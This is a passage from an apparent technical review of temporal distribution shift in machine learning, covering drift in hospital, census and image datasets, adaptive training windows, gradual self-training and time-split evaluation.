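WILDS considered a similar explanation for the satellite images. A new sensor, WorldView-3, began operating in 2014, after the training period. WILDS found no sharp difference in performance from its introduction and concluded from the gradual decline that other factors were responsible. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden effect, but a new satellite, like the scanner, can cause a gradual decline if it supplies a growing share of the images. Comparing images from different sensors in the same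 year and region would be a better test.

### Blood tests before and during the pandemic

A COVID-19 study shows how the term "domain shift" can lump together several kinds of change. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the results of PCR tests, the standard laboratory test for the virus, from routine blood tests. All the data came from one hospital in Linz, Austria, and included 70,870 cases from 2019, which the researchers assumed to be negative, and 9,014 from 2020, of which 1,037 included a positive test. The researchers define domain shifts as changes in the distribution over time.

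They tested the models in three ways. The table shows the AUC of a random forest.

| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from 2019 and 2020 | Random selection from 2019 and 2020 | 0.965 |
| 2019 and a random selection from 2020 | The rest of 2020 | 0.914 |
| 2019 and 2020 up to October | November and December 2020 | 0.796 |

The fall from 0.965 to 0.914 is not due to time alone, because the researchers selected patients differently in the two years. The 2019 group includes blood tests from a broad range of patients. The 2020 group includes only patients who had a PCR test within 48 hours of a blood test, and doctors may already have suspected COVID-19 in many of them. Inpatients make up 60% of the 2019 group and 88% of the 2020 group.

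In the first test, about 90% of the negative cases come from 2019, while every positive case comes from 2020. A model can therefore score well partly by detecting which group a patient belongs to, as the gas classifiers did by detecting the recording session. The second test removes this advantage. Roland and colleagues give a similar explanation and suggest that patients with COVID-like symptoms have similar blood values whether or not they are infected. If so, the second score would be lower than the first even if only the way of selecting patients had changed between 2019 and 2020.

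The third test is closer to a purely temporal comparison, since the hospital and the selection rule stayed the same during 2020. The share of positive cases in the test data rose from about 8% in the second test to 32% in the third. But a pure label shift cannot explain the lower AUC, because a given model's AUC doesn't depend on the share of positive cases.

Drift may still not explain all of the fall from 0.914 to 0.796. Most of the hospital's positive cases occurred in November and December, so the model in the third test had at most the 291 earlier cases to learn from, while the model in the second had roughly 600. A fairer comparison would give both models the same number of positive cases. The season also changed, and Roland and colleagues mention that blood values can vary with the time of year.

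Roland and colleagues did not test their models at other hospitals, and they warn that there might be a further domain shift between hospitals. Their findings therefore concern time and patient selection, even though the paper's title mentions only domain shifts.

### States and years in the US census

Few datasets allow a direct comparison of time and place on the same task. The American Community Survey does, because the US Census Bureau sends it to about 3.5 million households every year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) turns the survey's results from 2014 to 2018 into prediction tasks for each state. In the main example, a model uses information such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

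Ding and colleagues trained models on data from one state and tested them on the others. Accuracy varied substantially. Both accuracy and the difference between the shares of white and Black people predicted to have a high income could rise or fall. They then trained a model on 2014 data from the whole country and tested it on data from each year through 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, while the difference between the groups hardly changed. They ask why results appear more stable over time than between places.

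One possible answer is that the first experiment uses models of single states, while the second uses a model of the whole country. If incomes become easier to predict in some states and harder in others, the changes can cancel out in the national average. A fair comparison of time and place would test each state's 2014 model both on other states in 2014 and on the same state in later years.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) uses models of single states to study both kinds of shift. In one example, a state's 2014 model became less accurate by 2018, while the difference between its predictions for men and women grew. This shows that a stable national average does not guarantee stability in a particular state, but it does not contradict the results of Ding and colleagues, who compared racial groups nationally.

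Chen and colleagues also used a conditional independence test to score how much each variable had shifted. Between states, the scores were 0.255 for race, about 0.036 for sex and for weekly working hours, and 0.027 for type of employer. The score for the label, whether income was above $50,000, was 0.0001. Within states, between 2014 and 2018, the label's score was 0.1 and every input's score was below 0.01. They conclude that differences between states are closer to covariate shift and changes over time are closer to label shift.

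A plausible reason for the second result is that wages rose while the threshold stayed at $50,000. Someone with the same job and education would then be more likely to earn above the threshold in 2018. That would change $P(Y\mid X)$, as label shift usually does. Part of the temporal shift would also come from how the researchers defined the label, and a threshold that rose with average wages might remove much of it.

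*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also studies census data but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. It compares models across states, cities and years, and divides each loss of accuracy into two parts using inputs common in both the training and the test data. The loss on these shared inputs comes from a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, and the rest comes from a change in which inputs are common. The table shows four of the comparisons.

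| Prediction task | Trained on | Tested on | Loss of accuracy | Share due to $P(Y\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |

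Among the natural shifts studied, changes in the inputs were prominent only over time. The two insurance comparisons are especially useful because they share the same task. Changes in the inputs lowered performance by similar amounts in both, about 5.6 points between the two years in New York and 6.3 points between Nebraska and Louisiana. Changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ lowered it by less than one point in New York but by about ten between the two states. In this example, the way the label depends on the inputs differs much more between the places than between the years.

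Chen and colleagues interpret differences between states as covariate shift, while Liu and colleagues interpret them mostly as concept shift. They can both be right about their own data, because Chen and colleagues measured how much each variable had shifted, while Liu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, and a large shift doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. Liu and colleagues also concentrated on the most harmful cases. In 87% of the 169 comparisons where accuracy fell by more than eight points, changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounted for over half of the loss. Such a sample may well contain more concept shift than a sample of all differences between states. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the revised version of Liu and colleagues' paper, again finds that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ are the most common kind of shift in their datasets.

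The choice of inputs also matters. Liu and colleagues suspected that English proficiency affects incomes differently in California and Puerto Rico, where Spanish is the main language. When they added it to the inputs, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it did not significantly improve a model trained in California and used in South Dakota. As with the private and company email accounts, most of the apparent change in $P(Y\mid X)$ between California and Puerto Rico came from a variable missing from the data.

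These comparisons all involve short periods. The income studies cover 2014 to 2018, when the United States had no recession, and the insurance result comes from one pair of years in one state. They show that, for some tasks, moving a model to another state can do more harm than using it for several more years. They provide little evidence about what happens over decades, in a crisis or in other countries. The survey questions also stayed much the same throughout, so the comparisons include little of the change in measurement that did so much harm in the hospital records. Five annual datasets are too few to distinguish a lasting trend from a temporary change, so they are a poor test of whether knowing the order of the years would help.

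## What gradual change allows a learner to do

Knowing the order of the periods is most useful when each one differs only a little from the one before. A learner can then work out how much old data to keep, and can sometimes track the drift without new labels. Comparison with a general result about two domains, which ignores order, shows how much the assumption of gradual change adds.

### The past and the present as two domains

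Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a model that learns in one domain and then works in another, with nothing in between. For every rule $h$ in the class that the learner chooses from, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\, d(P_{\text{old}},P_{\text{new}})+\lambda$$

The first term on the right is the rule's error rate in the old domain. The distance $d$ depends only on the inputs. Two rules in the class may disagree on a larger share of the inputs in one domain than in the other, and half of $d$ is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single rule in the class can achieve.

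The proof compares $h$ with the best joint rule, $h^*$. In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher in the new domain than in the old one, and in the old domain they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

For the word filter, the bound is correct but loose. In the covariate-shift example, the share of emails with the word rose from 30% to 60%, so $\tfrac12 d$ is 30 points. The filter's rule is the best joint rule, with error rates of 13% before the shift and 16% after it, so $\lambda$ is their sum, 29 points. The bound is 13 + 30 + 29, or 72%, while the actual error was 16%. In the concept-shift example, the inputs did not change, so $d$ is zero. The same rule is the best joint rule, with error rates of 13% and 28%, so $\lambda$ is 41 points. The bound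 is 13 + 0 + 41, or 54%, while the actual error was 28%.

A learner can estimate $d$ from unlabeled inputs by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but $\lambda$ depends on labels from both domains. Ben-David and colleagues focus mainly on cases where $\lambda$ is small. If it is large, no rule in the class works well in both domains, and training on the old domain alone is unlikely to produce a rule that works well in the new one.

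A large shift can make the bound useless even when $\lambda$ is zero. If two rules in the class agree on every old input and disagree on every new one, $\tfrac12 d$ is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. This can easily happen with images, because a flexible class contains rules that separate portraits from the 1920s and the 1970s almost perfectly.

A learner can benefit from gradual change only if it updates the model along the way. Splitting the shift into small steps does not improve the bound for a fixed model, because the distances between successive steps add up to at least the distance from start to end.

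### How far back to look

Suppose labeled examples arrive one at a time, and the learner trains on the latest $r$ of them. A small $r$ leaves too few examples to choose a rule reliably, which Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) call statistical error in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. A large $r$ includes examples that are out of date, and they call the resulting error drift error.

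The statistical error depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For example, suppose each rule compares one sensor reading with a cutoff and can assign either class to readings above it. These rules can label two different readings in all four ways, but they cannot give the middle of three readings a different label from the other two, so $v=2$. For linear rules with nine input variables, $v=10$.

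Let $D$ be the most that any rule's error rate can change from one example to the next. Leaving out constants, the learned rule's error exceeds that of the best current rule by at most

$$\sqrt{v/r}+rD$$

The first term is the statistical error and the second is the drift error. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

$$r=\left(\frac{v}{4D^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

and at this window the bound is of order $(vD)^{1/3}$. The table shows the trade-off for $v=10$ and $D=0.00001$, with all constants set to one.

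| Window $r$ | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 20,000 | 0.022 | 0.200 | 0.222 |

The best window is about 2,900 examples. With ten times the drift, it shrinks to about 630, and the bound rises to 0.19. The real constants are not equal to 1, so these figures show only how the bound scales, not the actual error rate.

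Enough data would bring the excess error arbitrarily close to zero if there were no drift. Drift means that a longer history eventually stops helping, but collecting examples faster still helps. At 1,000 emails a day, $D=0.00001$ means error rates can change by one percentage point a day, and the best window covers about three days. If 10,000 emails arrived each day and the world changed at the same speed, $D$ would be a tenth as large. The best window would then hold about 13,600 emails, or about 1.4 days of mail, and the bound would fall to 0.041.

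No method that knows only the limit $D$ can improve on the order $(vD)^{1/3}$, but cleaner labels allow a better result. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies pure concept shift, where the input distribution stays fixed and some rule in the class labels every example without error, though that rule changes over time. In this setting the statistical error falls like $v/r$, up to a logarithmic factor, and the best achievable error is of order $\sqrt{vD}$. With the same numbers and constants of one, the best window is 1,000 examples and the bound is 0.02. Concept shift is therefore not always the hardest kind of shift for a learner that receives fresh labels, and label noise can matter more.

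### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

In practice nobody knows $D$. It is also hard to estimate, because a stream may supply only one example from each $P_t$. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose the window without estimating it:

1. Start with a window of $r=1$.
2. For every rule in the class, compare the average error on the latest $r$ examples with that on the latest $2r$, and find the largest difference.
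3. If this difference is at most $4S(r)$, double $r$ and repeat the comparison. $S(r)$ is a limit on the sampling error, of order $\sqrt{v/r}$.
4. If the difference is larger, or the data run out, stop and train on the latest $r$ examples.

When the two windows agree, doubling is safe because it lowers the statistical error by more than it can raise the drift error, provided the bound includes a large enough constant. When they disagree by more than chance would explain, the distribution at one of the latest $2r$ steps must be far from the present one. Any longer window also includes that step, so its guarantee could not be much better.

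In the simplest case, the learner estimates only the current share of spam among emails with a certain word. In this example, that share fell from 80% to 30% at New Year, and 3,000 such emails have arrived since. For a single share, $S(r)=1/\sqrt r$ is a reasonable limit, since it is at least two standard errors. The latest 1,024 and the latest 2,048 emails both contain about 30% spam, so the window doubles to 2,048. The latest 4,096 include 1,096 from before the change and contain about 43% spam. This 13-point difference exceeds the 9 points the algorithm allows, so the window stays at 2,048. Someone who knew the date of the change would have used all 3,000.

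Ordinary training can carry out step 2, even for a class with infinitely many rules. The learner takes the latest $2r$ examples, flips the labels in the newer half, and looks for the rule with the fewest errors on all $2r$. If nothing has changed, a rule that fits the older half must do badly on the flipped half. If a rule does well on both, the two halves differed before the flip. Finding the exact best rule is computationally hard for many classes, and an approximate search weakens the guarantee.

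That guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a $\delta$ that the user chooses. The excess error is at most a constant times

$$\min_{r}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{r}}+\max_{t<r}\lVert P_T-P_{T-t}\rVert+\sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(r+1)/\delta)}{r}}\right]$$

where $P_T$ is the present distribution and $\lVert P_T-P_{T-t}\rVert$ is the largest difference in any rule's error rate between now and $t$ steps ago. Up to the constant and the small last term, the algorithm does as well as if it had known the drift in advance. If there is no drift, it uses more than half of the data, and its guarantee is of nearly the same order as with all of them. It can also do better than the calculation with $D$ if the distribution moves back and forth, because the bound depends on the distance from the present and not on the length of the path. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can do substantially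 better in the worst case.

The examples must be independent of one another, although their distributions may differ. Spam often violates this condition. If someone sends 500 near-identical messages in an hour, $S(r)$ counts them as 500 independent examples, although they contain little more information than one. The two windows may then differ because of a single burst, causing the algorithm to stop too early.

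The algorithm also requires advance knowledge of how fast the sampling error falls. For example, an online shop estimating each product's share of sales would need to know the number of products, which changes with its stock. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this requirement for such frequency estimates by calculating the sampling error from the data.

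### Adaptive windows on real data

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use a similar comparison of windows to choose among trained models. They tested it on two data streams. One task was to estimate the share of new machine-learning papers on arXiv that concerned deep learning, each week from March 2020 to the end of 2023. The other was to predict the prices of apartments sold in Dubai, each month from 2008 to 2023. The candidate models were trained on the latest 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 periods. The table shows the error when they chose among these models using validation data from a fixed window or an adaptive one.

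| Validation window | Deep-learning papers (excess squared error, in thousandths) | Dubai apartments (squared error of log price) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

Long windows worked best for the papers, whose topics changed slowly, and short windows for the apartments, whose prices changed abruptly. The adaptive window was never the best, but it avoided the large errors made by windows that were much too long or too short. A fixed window of 16 periods did as well as the adaptive one on both streams, but nobody could have known beforehand to choose that length.

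A poor choice of window can be expensive. In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023), Huang and Wang used emergency department visits in New York City to decide how many nurses a hospital should schedule each week. Using data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week's data. Their adaptive method, which they summarize as "expansion until proven guilty", cost between 3% and 64% less than the alternatives they tried.

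All these methods look for a recent stretch in which little has changed. If the quantity of interest keeps rising and falling, that stretch may be so short that an average over it is noisy. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses wavelets, which represent a sequence as a sum of short and long patterns. The method shrinks every pattern's contribution, removes those small enough to be noise, and takes the latest value of what remains as its estimate.

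Baby and colleagues tested the algorithm of Mazzetto and Upfal on an artificial signal that oscillates at a changing speed. With little noise, its mean squared error was 0.511, compared with 0.068 for simple step-shaped wavelets and 0.007 for smoother ones. Its error was almost the same with five times as much noise, which suggests that its windows were far too long. The test used the constants that the theory recommends, which make the algorithm slow to stop lengthening its windows.

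The advantage was much smaller on the Dubai prices. With 1% of the data for validation, the step-shaped wavelets had an error of 0.072, compared with 0.079 for the adaptive window of Han and colleagues. With 5%, the adaptive window was slightly better, at 0.072 against 0.074. Real prices may jump too often for smooth patterns to help much.

### Following a drift without labels

Labels for recent data are often expensive or arrive late. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies a learner that has labels only for the first period and unlabeled inputs for all later periods. Its method, gradual self-training, uses the current model to label the next period's inputs, trains a new model on those labels, and repeats this for each period in order.

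In the drifting gas sensor example, the new sensor reads 1 for gas A and 2 for gas B, and the cutoff is 1.5. A month later the readings are 1.1 and 2.1. The old cutoff still labels them correctly, so the learner can use those labels to move the cutoff to 1.6, midway between the two groups. If it repeats this every month, after ten months the readings are 2 and 3 and the cutoff is 2.5, and the learner has needed no new labels from outside. If it had waited ten months and then applied the original cutoff, it would have labeled every reading gas B, and training on those labels would not have helped it tell the gases apart.

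The learner can detect this concept shift from unlabeled inputs because it also assumes that each group moves only a short distance at a time. Without an added assumption, unlabeled inputs are not enough to detect a shift like this one.

For linear models, Kumar and colleagues make that assumption precise. In every period, some linear rule must separate the classes well, with a gap (the margin) between the boundary and most of the examples. Between one period and the next, each class may move only so far that one could match every old example with a new one less than a margin away. The share of each class must stay the same, so the theory excludes label shift. Suppose the shift per period is a fraction $s$ of the margin. Apart from sampling error and the loss of the best possible rule, one round of self-training then multiplies the loss by at most

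$$\frac{2}{1-s}$$

If $s$ is one half, the factor is 4, and a starting loss of 0.001 gives a bound above 1 after five periods. Such a fast-growing bound is partly justified, because Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss roughly doubles every two periods until it is large. But if the classes are perfectly separable and unlabeled data are unlimited, the error stays at zero. Kumar and colleagues also give a case where a perfect initial model misclassifies every example two periods later, and self-training directly on that later period does not help.

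They tested the method on the yearbook portraits and on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. The first 2,000 portraits, from 1905 to 1935, were labeled. The next 14,000 were unlabeled, and the test period was 1969 to 1973. The table shows the accuracy on the final period.

| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the final period only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
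| Self-training on all unlabeled data, pooled | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The comparison with pooled data is the most informative, because both methods had the same inputs and only gradual self-training used their order. Using the order raised accuracy by 50 percentage points on the digits, where the researchers had made the drift perfectly regular, and by 5 points on the portraits. The original model had been right on 98% of held-out portraits from its own years, so gradual self-training recovered a little more than a third of the lost accuracy.

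Two details of the method are essential. A cutoff of 1.5 also fits the second month's labels perfectly, so something besides fit has to move the cutoff, such as a preference for the middle of the gap. Regularization, a penalty or constraint on the model during training, can do this. In a separate run, removing it lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits. The learner also has to turn the old model's probabilities into definite labels, because a new model trained on the probabilities themselves can match them exactly by staying identical to the old one.

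The number of periods matters too. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the exponential bound with one that grows only linearly. For a starting error $\varepsilon_0$, $T$ periods with $n$ unlabeled examples each, and an average distance $\Delta$ between neighboring periods, the final error is at most

$$\varepsilon_0+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

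The $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. The product $T\Delta$ is the length of the path from the first distribution to the last, and $T/\sqrt n$ is the sampling error that builds up with each relabeling. For a given path, the bound implies that some intermediate number of steps is best, and on four datasets the error first fell and then rose as $T$ grew.

This bound is better, but it does not show that self-training beats leaving the model alone. Wang and colleagues also prove that any fixed model's error differs between two distributions by at most a constant times the distance between them. The first and last periods are at most $T\Delta$ apart, so the original model's error is at most $\varepsilon_0+O(T\Delta)$ without any adaptation. The evidence that self-training helps comes from the experiments and from the separable case of Kumar and colleagues.

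Later work confirms the value of intermediate data. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) tests a method on digits rotated by 60 degrees, using one intermediate set. The best rotation for that set was about 30 degrees, and omitting the set did more harm than choosing a poor angle. Where intermediate data are sparse, researchers can try to generate them, as *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes. For data that change over time, an easier precaution is to store unlabeled inputs as they arrive, since nobody can collect them later.

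### Breaks, mixtures and seasons

Both approaches work poorly just after a sudden break. In the earlier example, where the share of spam fell from 80% to 30%, suppose that only 100 emails have arrived since the change, after 10,000 older ones. The latest 128 emails contain about 41% spam and the latest 256 about 60%. The algorithm allows a difference of 35 points for such small samples, so this difference of 20 doesn't stop it from doubling the window. It keeps doubling until the window holds 8,192 emails, and estimates the share of spam at 79%. It first detects the change after about 360 new emails. The guarantee still holds, but its constants are too large for it to be informative at such sample sizes.

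A more sensitive threshold would react sooner but cause more false alarms. But some loss is unavoidable when the learner must decide before seeing any data from the new period. Huang and Wang's bound on total loss therefore includes a separate term for each break, which grows with the size of the break.

Self-training may never recover from a sudden change. If the gas sensor's offset jumps by 0.6 in one month, the readings become 1.6 and 2.6. Both are above the cutoff of 1.5, so the model labels both as gas B and then trains on those labels, with no examples labeled gas A. Similarly, when the Boston hospital gave heart rate a new code in 2008, the old model had no basis for labeling the new records correctly.

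A slow change can cause the same failure if each example that changes does so in one large jump. Kumar and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with intermediate sets that mixed upright digits with a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate sets. Gama and colleagues call this kind of change gradual, as when a hospital replaces its scanners in stages. The method needs what they call incremental change, in which every example shifts a little.

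The filter cannot adapt to the word that became a product name, for a different reason. The word's frequency did not change, so the filter labels the new emails as before, relearns the same rule, and remains wrong on 28% of them. The assumption of small movements fails here because the input records only whether the word is present, with no values in between. In a second version of their theory, Kumar and colleagues must also rule out two classes coming close enough to trade places unnoticed. A window of labeled data avoids these problems if the labels arrive promptly. If they arrive 5,000 examples late and $D$ is 0.00001, the delay adds at most 0.05 to the drift error.

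Windows that grow backward from the present can also waste data when the pattern is seasonal. In early December, the most useful data may come from last winter, but the window stops growing when it reaches the autumn data. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not use seasons or trends, and suggest that future methods should draw on the more distant past. A model of the seasons could do so, though Huang and Wang warn that a wrong model may select past data that differ greatly from the present. The proof that windows are nearly optimal does not rule out such improvements, because it concerns the worst case for a learner that knows nothing about the pattern of change.

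When data change with the seasons, they return after a year to where they started, but a model updated by self-training accumulates errors from its own labels throughout that year. The original winter model might well do better the next winter than the updated one.

### The present and the future

The window guarantees of Mazzetto and Upfal concern $P_T$, the distribution at the moment of the latest example. If error rates can change by at most $D$ per example, a model's error rate can rise by up to $kD$ if it stays in use for $k$ more examples. With $D=0.00001$ and 1,000 emails a day, the rise can reach 1 percentage point after a day and 30 points after a month. After 100 days it can reach 100 points, so the limit on drift no longer excludes any error rate.

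Real drift is usually less harmful than this worst case, since it rarely moves in the most damaging direction at full speed. But the assumption of small steps limits only how far the distribution can move, not its direction. A learner that has to prepare for a distant period without new data needs a further assumption about direction, for example that the model's best parameters will continue to follow their recent trend.

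## How the effect of passing time is measured

To estimate how well a model will do on future data, researchers use a time split. They pick a past date, train the model on data from before it, and test the model on data from after it. The more common random split assigns examples to the training and test sets by chance, regardless of date.

### What a random split measures

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) tests six models that predict a Canadian Coast Guard ship's fuel consumption from data recorded once a second. The researchers trained each model on a random 80% of the records, and again on the earliest 80%. A random split puts the records from just before and after almost every test record into the training set, so a model can score well by interpolating between them. With random splits, every model scored about as well on the test data as on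 the training data, which usually counts as a sign that a model generalizes. With the time split, models built from many decision trees scored far lower on the test data than on the training data, and their ranking relative to the other family of models reversed.

Other studies found gaps of different sizes. *SEROA* (2026) tested three classifiers that identify the service behind encrypted internet traffic. All three scored above 90% macro-F1 with a random split but only about 75% with a time split. In *Aeolus* (2025), models that predict flight delays had an AUC 0.057 higher on average with a random split than with a time split. A simple neural network had an AUC of 0.600 with the time split and 0.645 with the random split, but its accuracy was 69% with both, so the size of the gap also depends on the measure.

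Random splits can also distort comparisons between methods. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare methods for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as a list of loan applications. After excluding datasets with errors or unclear origins, they found that 53 contained data gathered over time that might drift, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time split. They therefore built a benchmark of eight dated datasets, with tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times.

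Rubachev and colleagues compared four methods using three time splits and three random splits of the same sizes. The methods generally scored better with random splits, and their ranking changed. XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees, beat the neural networks by a wider margin with random splits than with time splits. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may be less robust to drift, or better at exploiting training examples from around the same time as the test examples. It was still among the best methods with time splits, so using only random splits here would have exaggerated a real advantage.

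The gap between a random split and a time split reflects more than drift, because the two also test on different examples. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studies models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. On the first day after training, their AUC was about 0.014 lower than with a random split. Over four test days, the difference ranged from 0.016 lower to 0.004 higher. With a different start date, the first-day difference almost vanished. Some days are easier to predict than others, so the gap measured with a single time split depends partly on which day is tested.

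A time split can also introduce bias. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses only trials that have ended. Suppose the dataset was compiled at the end of 2025. It would include a trial that began in 2016 even if it ran for eight years, but a trial that began in 2024 only if it ran for less than two. A split by starting date would then fill the test set with short trials, which also tend to have fewer patients. The researchers split the trials by completion date instead, which made the training and test sets more alike.

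### Wild-Time's two protocols

Yao and colleagues test models in two ways. Their main protocol, Eval-Fix, uses a single split date. It trains a model on the timestamps up to that date and computes its score $R_t$ on each later timestamp $t$. If $\mathcal{T}^{ts}$ is the set of later timestamps, the two results are

$$\text{Avg}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^{ts}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}^{ts}}R_t,\qquad \text{Worst}=\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}^{ts}}R_t$$

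For comparison, in-distribution performance is measured on a held-out 10% of the examples from each training timestamp (20% for hospital data). The table shows the 2022 scores for ordinary training (ERM). The two hospital tasks use records from Boston to predict whether a patient will return within 15 days and whether a patient will die in the hospital.

| Task | Measure | In-distribution | Later periods | Fall in points |
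|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | accuracy | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| FMoW satellite images | accuracy | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission | accuracy | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Hospital deaths | AUC | 90.9% | 72.9% | 18.0 |
| HuffPost headlines | accuracy | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| arXiv titles | accuracy | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%. The drops in this table average about 11.5 points, or 15% of the starting scores, and only the two largest come close to 20%.

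Even 15% is probably more than a typical split date would give. For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried split dates that put between 40% and 80% of the timeline in the training period, and kept the one with the largest gap. That suits a benchmark meant to be difficult, but the scores are a poor estimate of how much performance models usually lose. Some scores also varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points for the later portraits and 9 for hospital deaths. In the hospital tasks, the inputs are ICD-9 codes and the later period includes the switch to ICD-10, so a change in record-keeping may explain part of the fall.

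The second protocol, Eval-Stream, imitates a model that someone updates regularly. At each timestamp $t$, it updates the model and then tests it on the next $K$ timestamps. If $R_{t,j}$ is the score at timestamp $j$ of the model trained up to $t$, the average after one update is

$$\bar R_t=\frac{R_{t,t+1}+\dots+R_{t,t+K}}{K}$$

and the overall result is the mean of $\bar R_t$ over all the updates. For the arXiv titles, $K$ is six years. This protocol depends less on the choice of one date, and a small $K$ suits models that will soon receive another update.

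### A table of scores by training cutoff and test period

The scores $R_{t,j}$ form a table with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period, which Holzinger and Colletti call a temporal drift matrix. The example below shows made-up accuracies for a spam filter. Each model is trained on all mail up to its cutoff and tested only on held-out mail.

| Trained through | Mail from 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
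|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90% | 85% | 79% | 72% |
| 2022 | 89% | 88% | 83% | 76% |
| 2023 | 89% | 88% | 85% | 79% |
| 2024 | 88% | 87% | 85% | 80% |

The diagonal, which runs from 90% to 80%, shows each model's score on the last year of its training period. The cells to its right show scores on later years.

Along a row, the same model is tested on mail from different years, so its score can fall because the model is out of date or because the later mail is harder to classify. Comparing models within a column helps separate these causes, because each model is tested on the same mail. The 2021 model's score falls from 90% to 72% by 2024, but a model trained through 2024 scores only 80% on that year's mail. About 10 of the 18 points lost therefore come from harder mail, and 8 from the model's age.

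Holzinger and Colletti summarize such a table by subtracting the average of the future cells from the average of the diagonal. Here that gives 85.75 − 79, or a "decay" of 6.75 points. This figure also mixes the two causes. If old models did as well as new ones, so that each future cell equaled the diagonal cell in its column, the decay would still be 2.75 points, because the difficult 2024 mail appears in three of the six future cells but only one of the four diagonal cells.

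### Stale models and harder data

According to Iovine and colleagues, researchers often interpret lower scores on later data than on in-distribution data as a failure to adapt, when the later data may simply be harder. The original mail stream allows an exact calculation of how much each factor contributes. After the covariate shift, the old filter's accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, and no other rule could do better, so the entire loss came from harder mail. After the concept shift, its accuracy fell from 87% to 72%, while the best new rule would have reached 84%. Of that 15-point loss, 3 points came from harder mail and 12 from the filter being out of date.

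To separate the two, Iovine and colleagues divide the accuracy of an old model by that of a reference model trained on the target period:

$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

Here $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$. The ratio is capped at 1 in case the old model does better. For the filter, the ratio would be 84/84 = 1 after the covariate shift and 72/84 = 0.86 after the concept shift.

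The main example comes from the yearbook portraits. For the years around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% on portraits from its training period but only 77% on those from the following years. That was about 90% of the reference models' average for those later years, so the reference models must have averaged about 77/0.9, or 86%. Of the 22 points lost, about 13 are due to the later portraits being harder and about 9 to the model being out of date.

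Other studies support the claim that these portraits were harder. Holzinger and Colletti's large convolutional network reached 97% on held-out portraits from 1944 after training on data up to that year, but only 86% on those from 1978 after training on data up to 1978. The similar hairstyles of the late 1970s may explain the difference.

But the same dataset also contains the opposite case, in which nearly all of the loss in accuracy was due to a stale model. For ordinary training, the lowest ratio of a model's accuracy to the reference models' accuracy that Iovine and colleagues report is 73%. Accuracy on later portraits never averaged below 70%, so the reference models must have been at least 96% accurate at that point.

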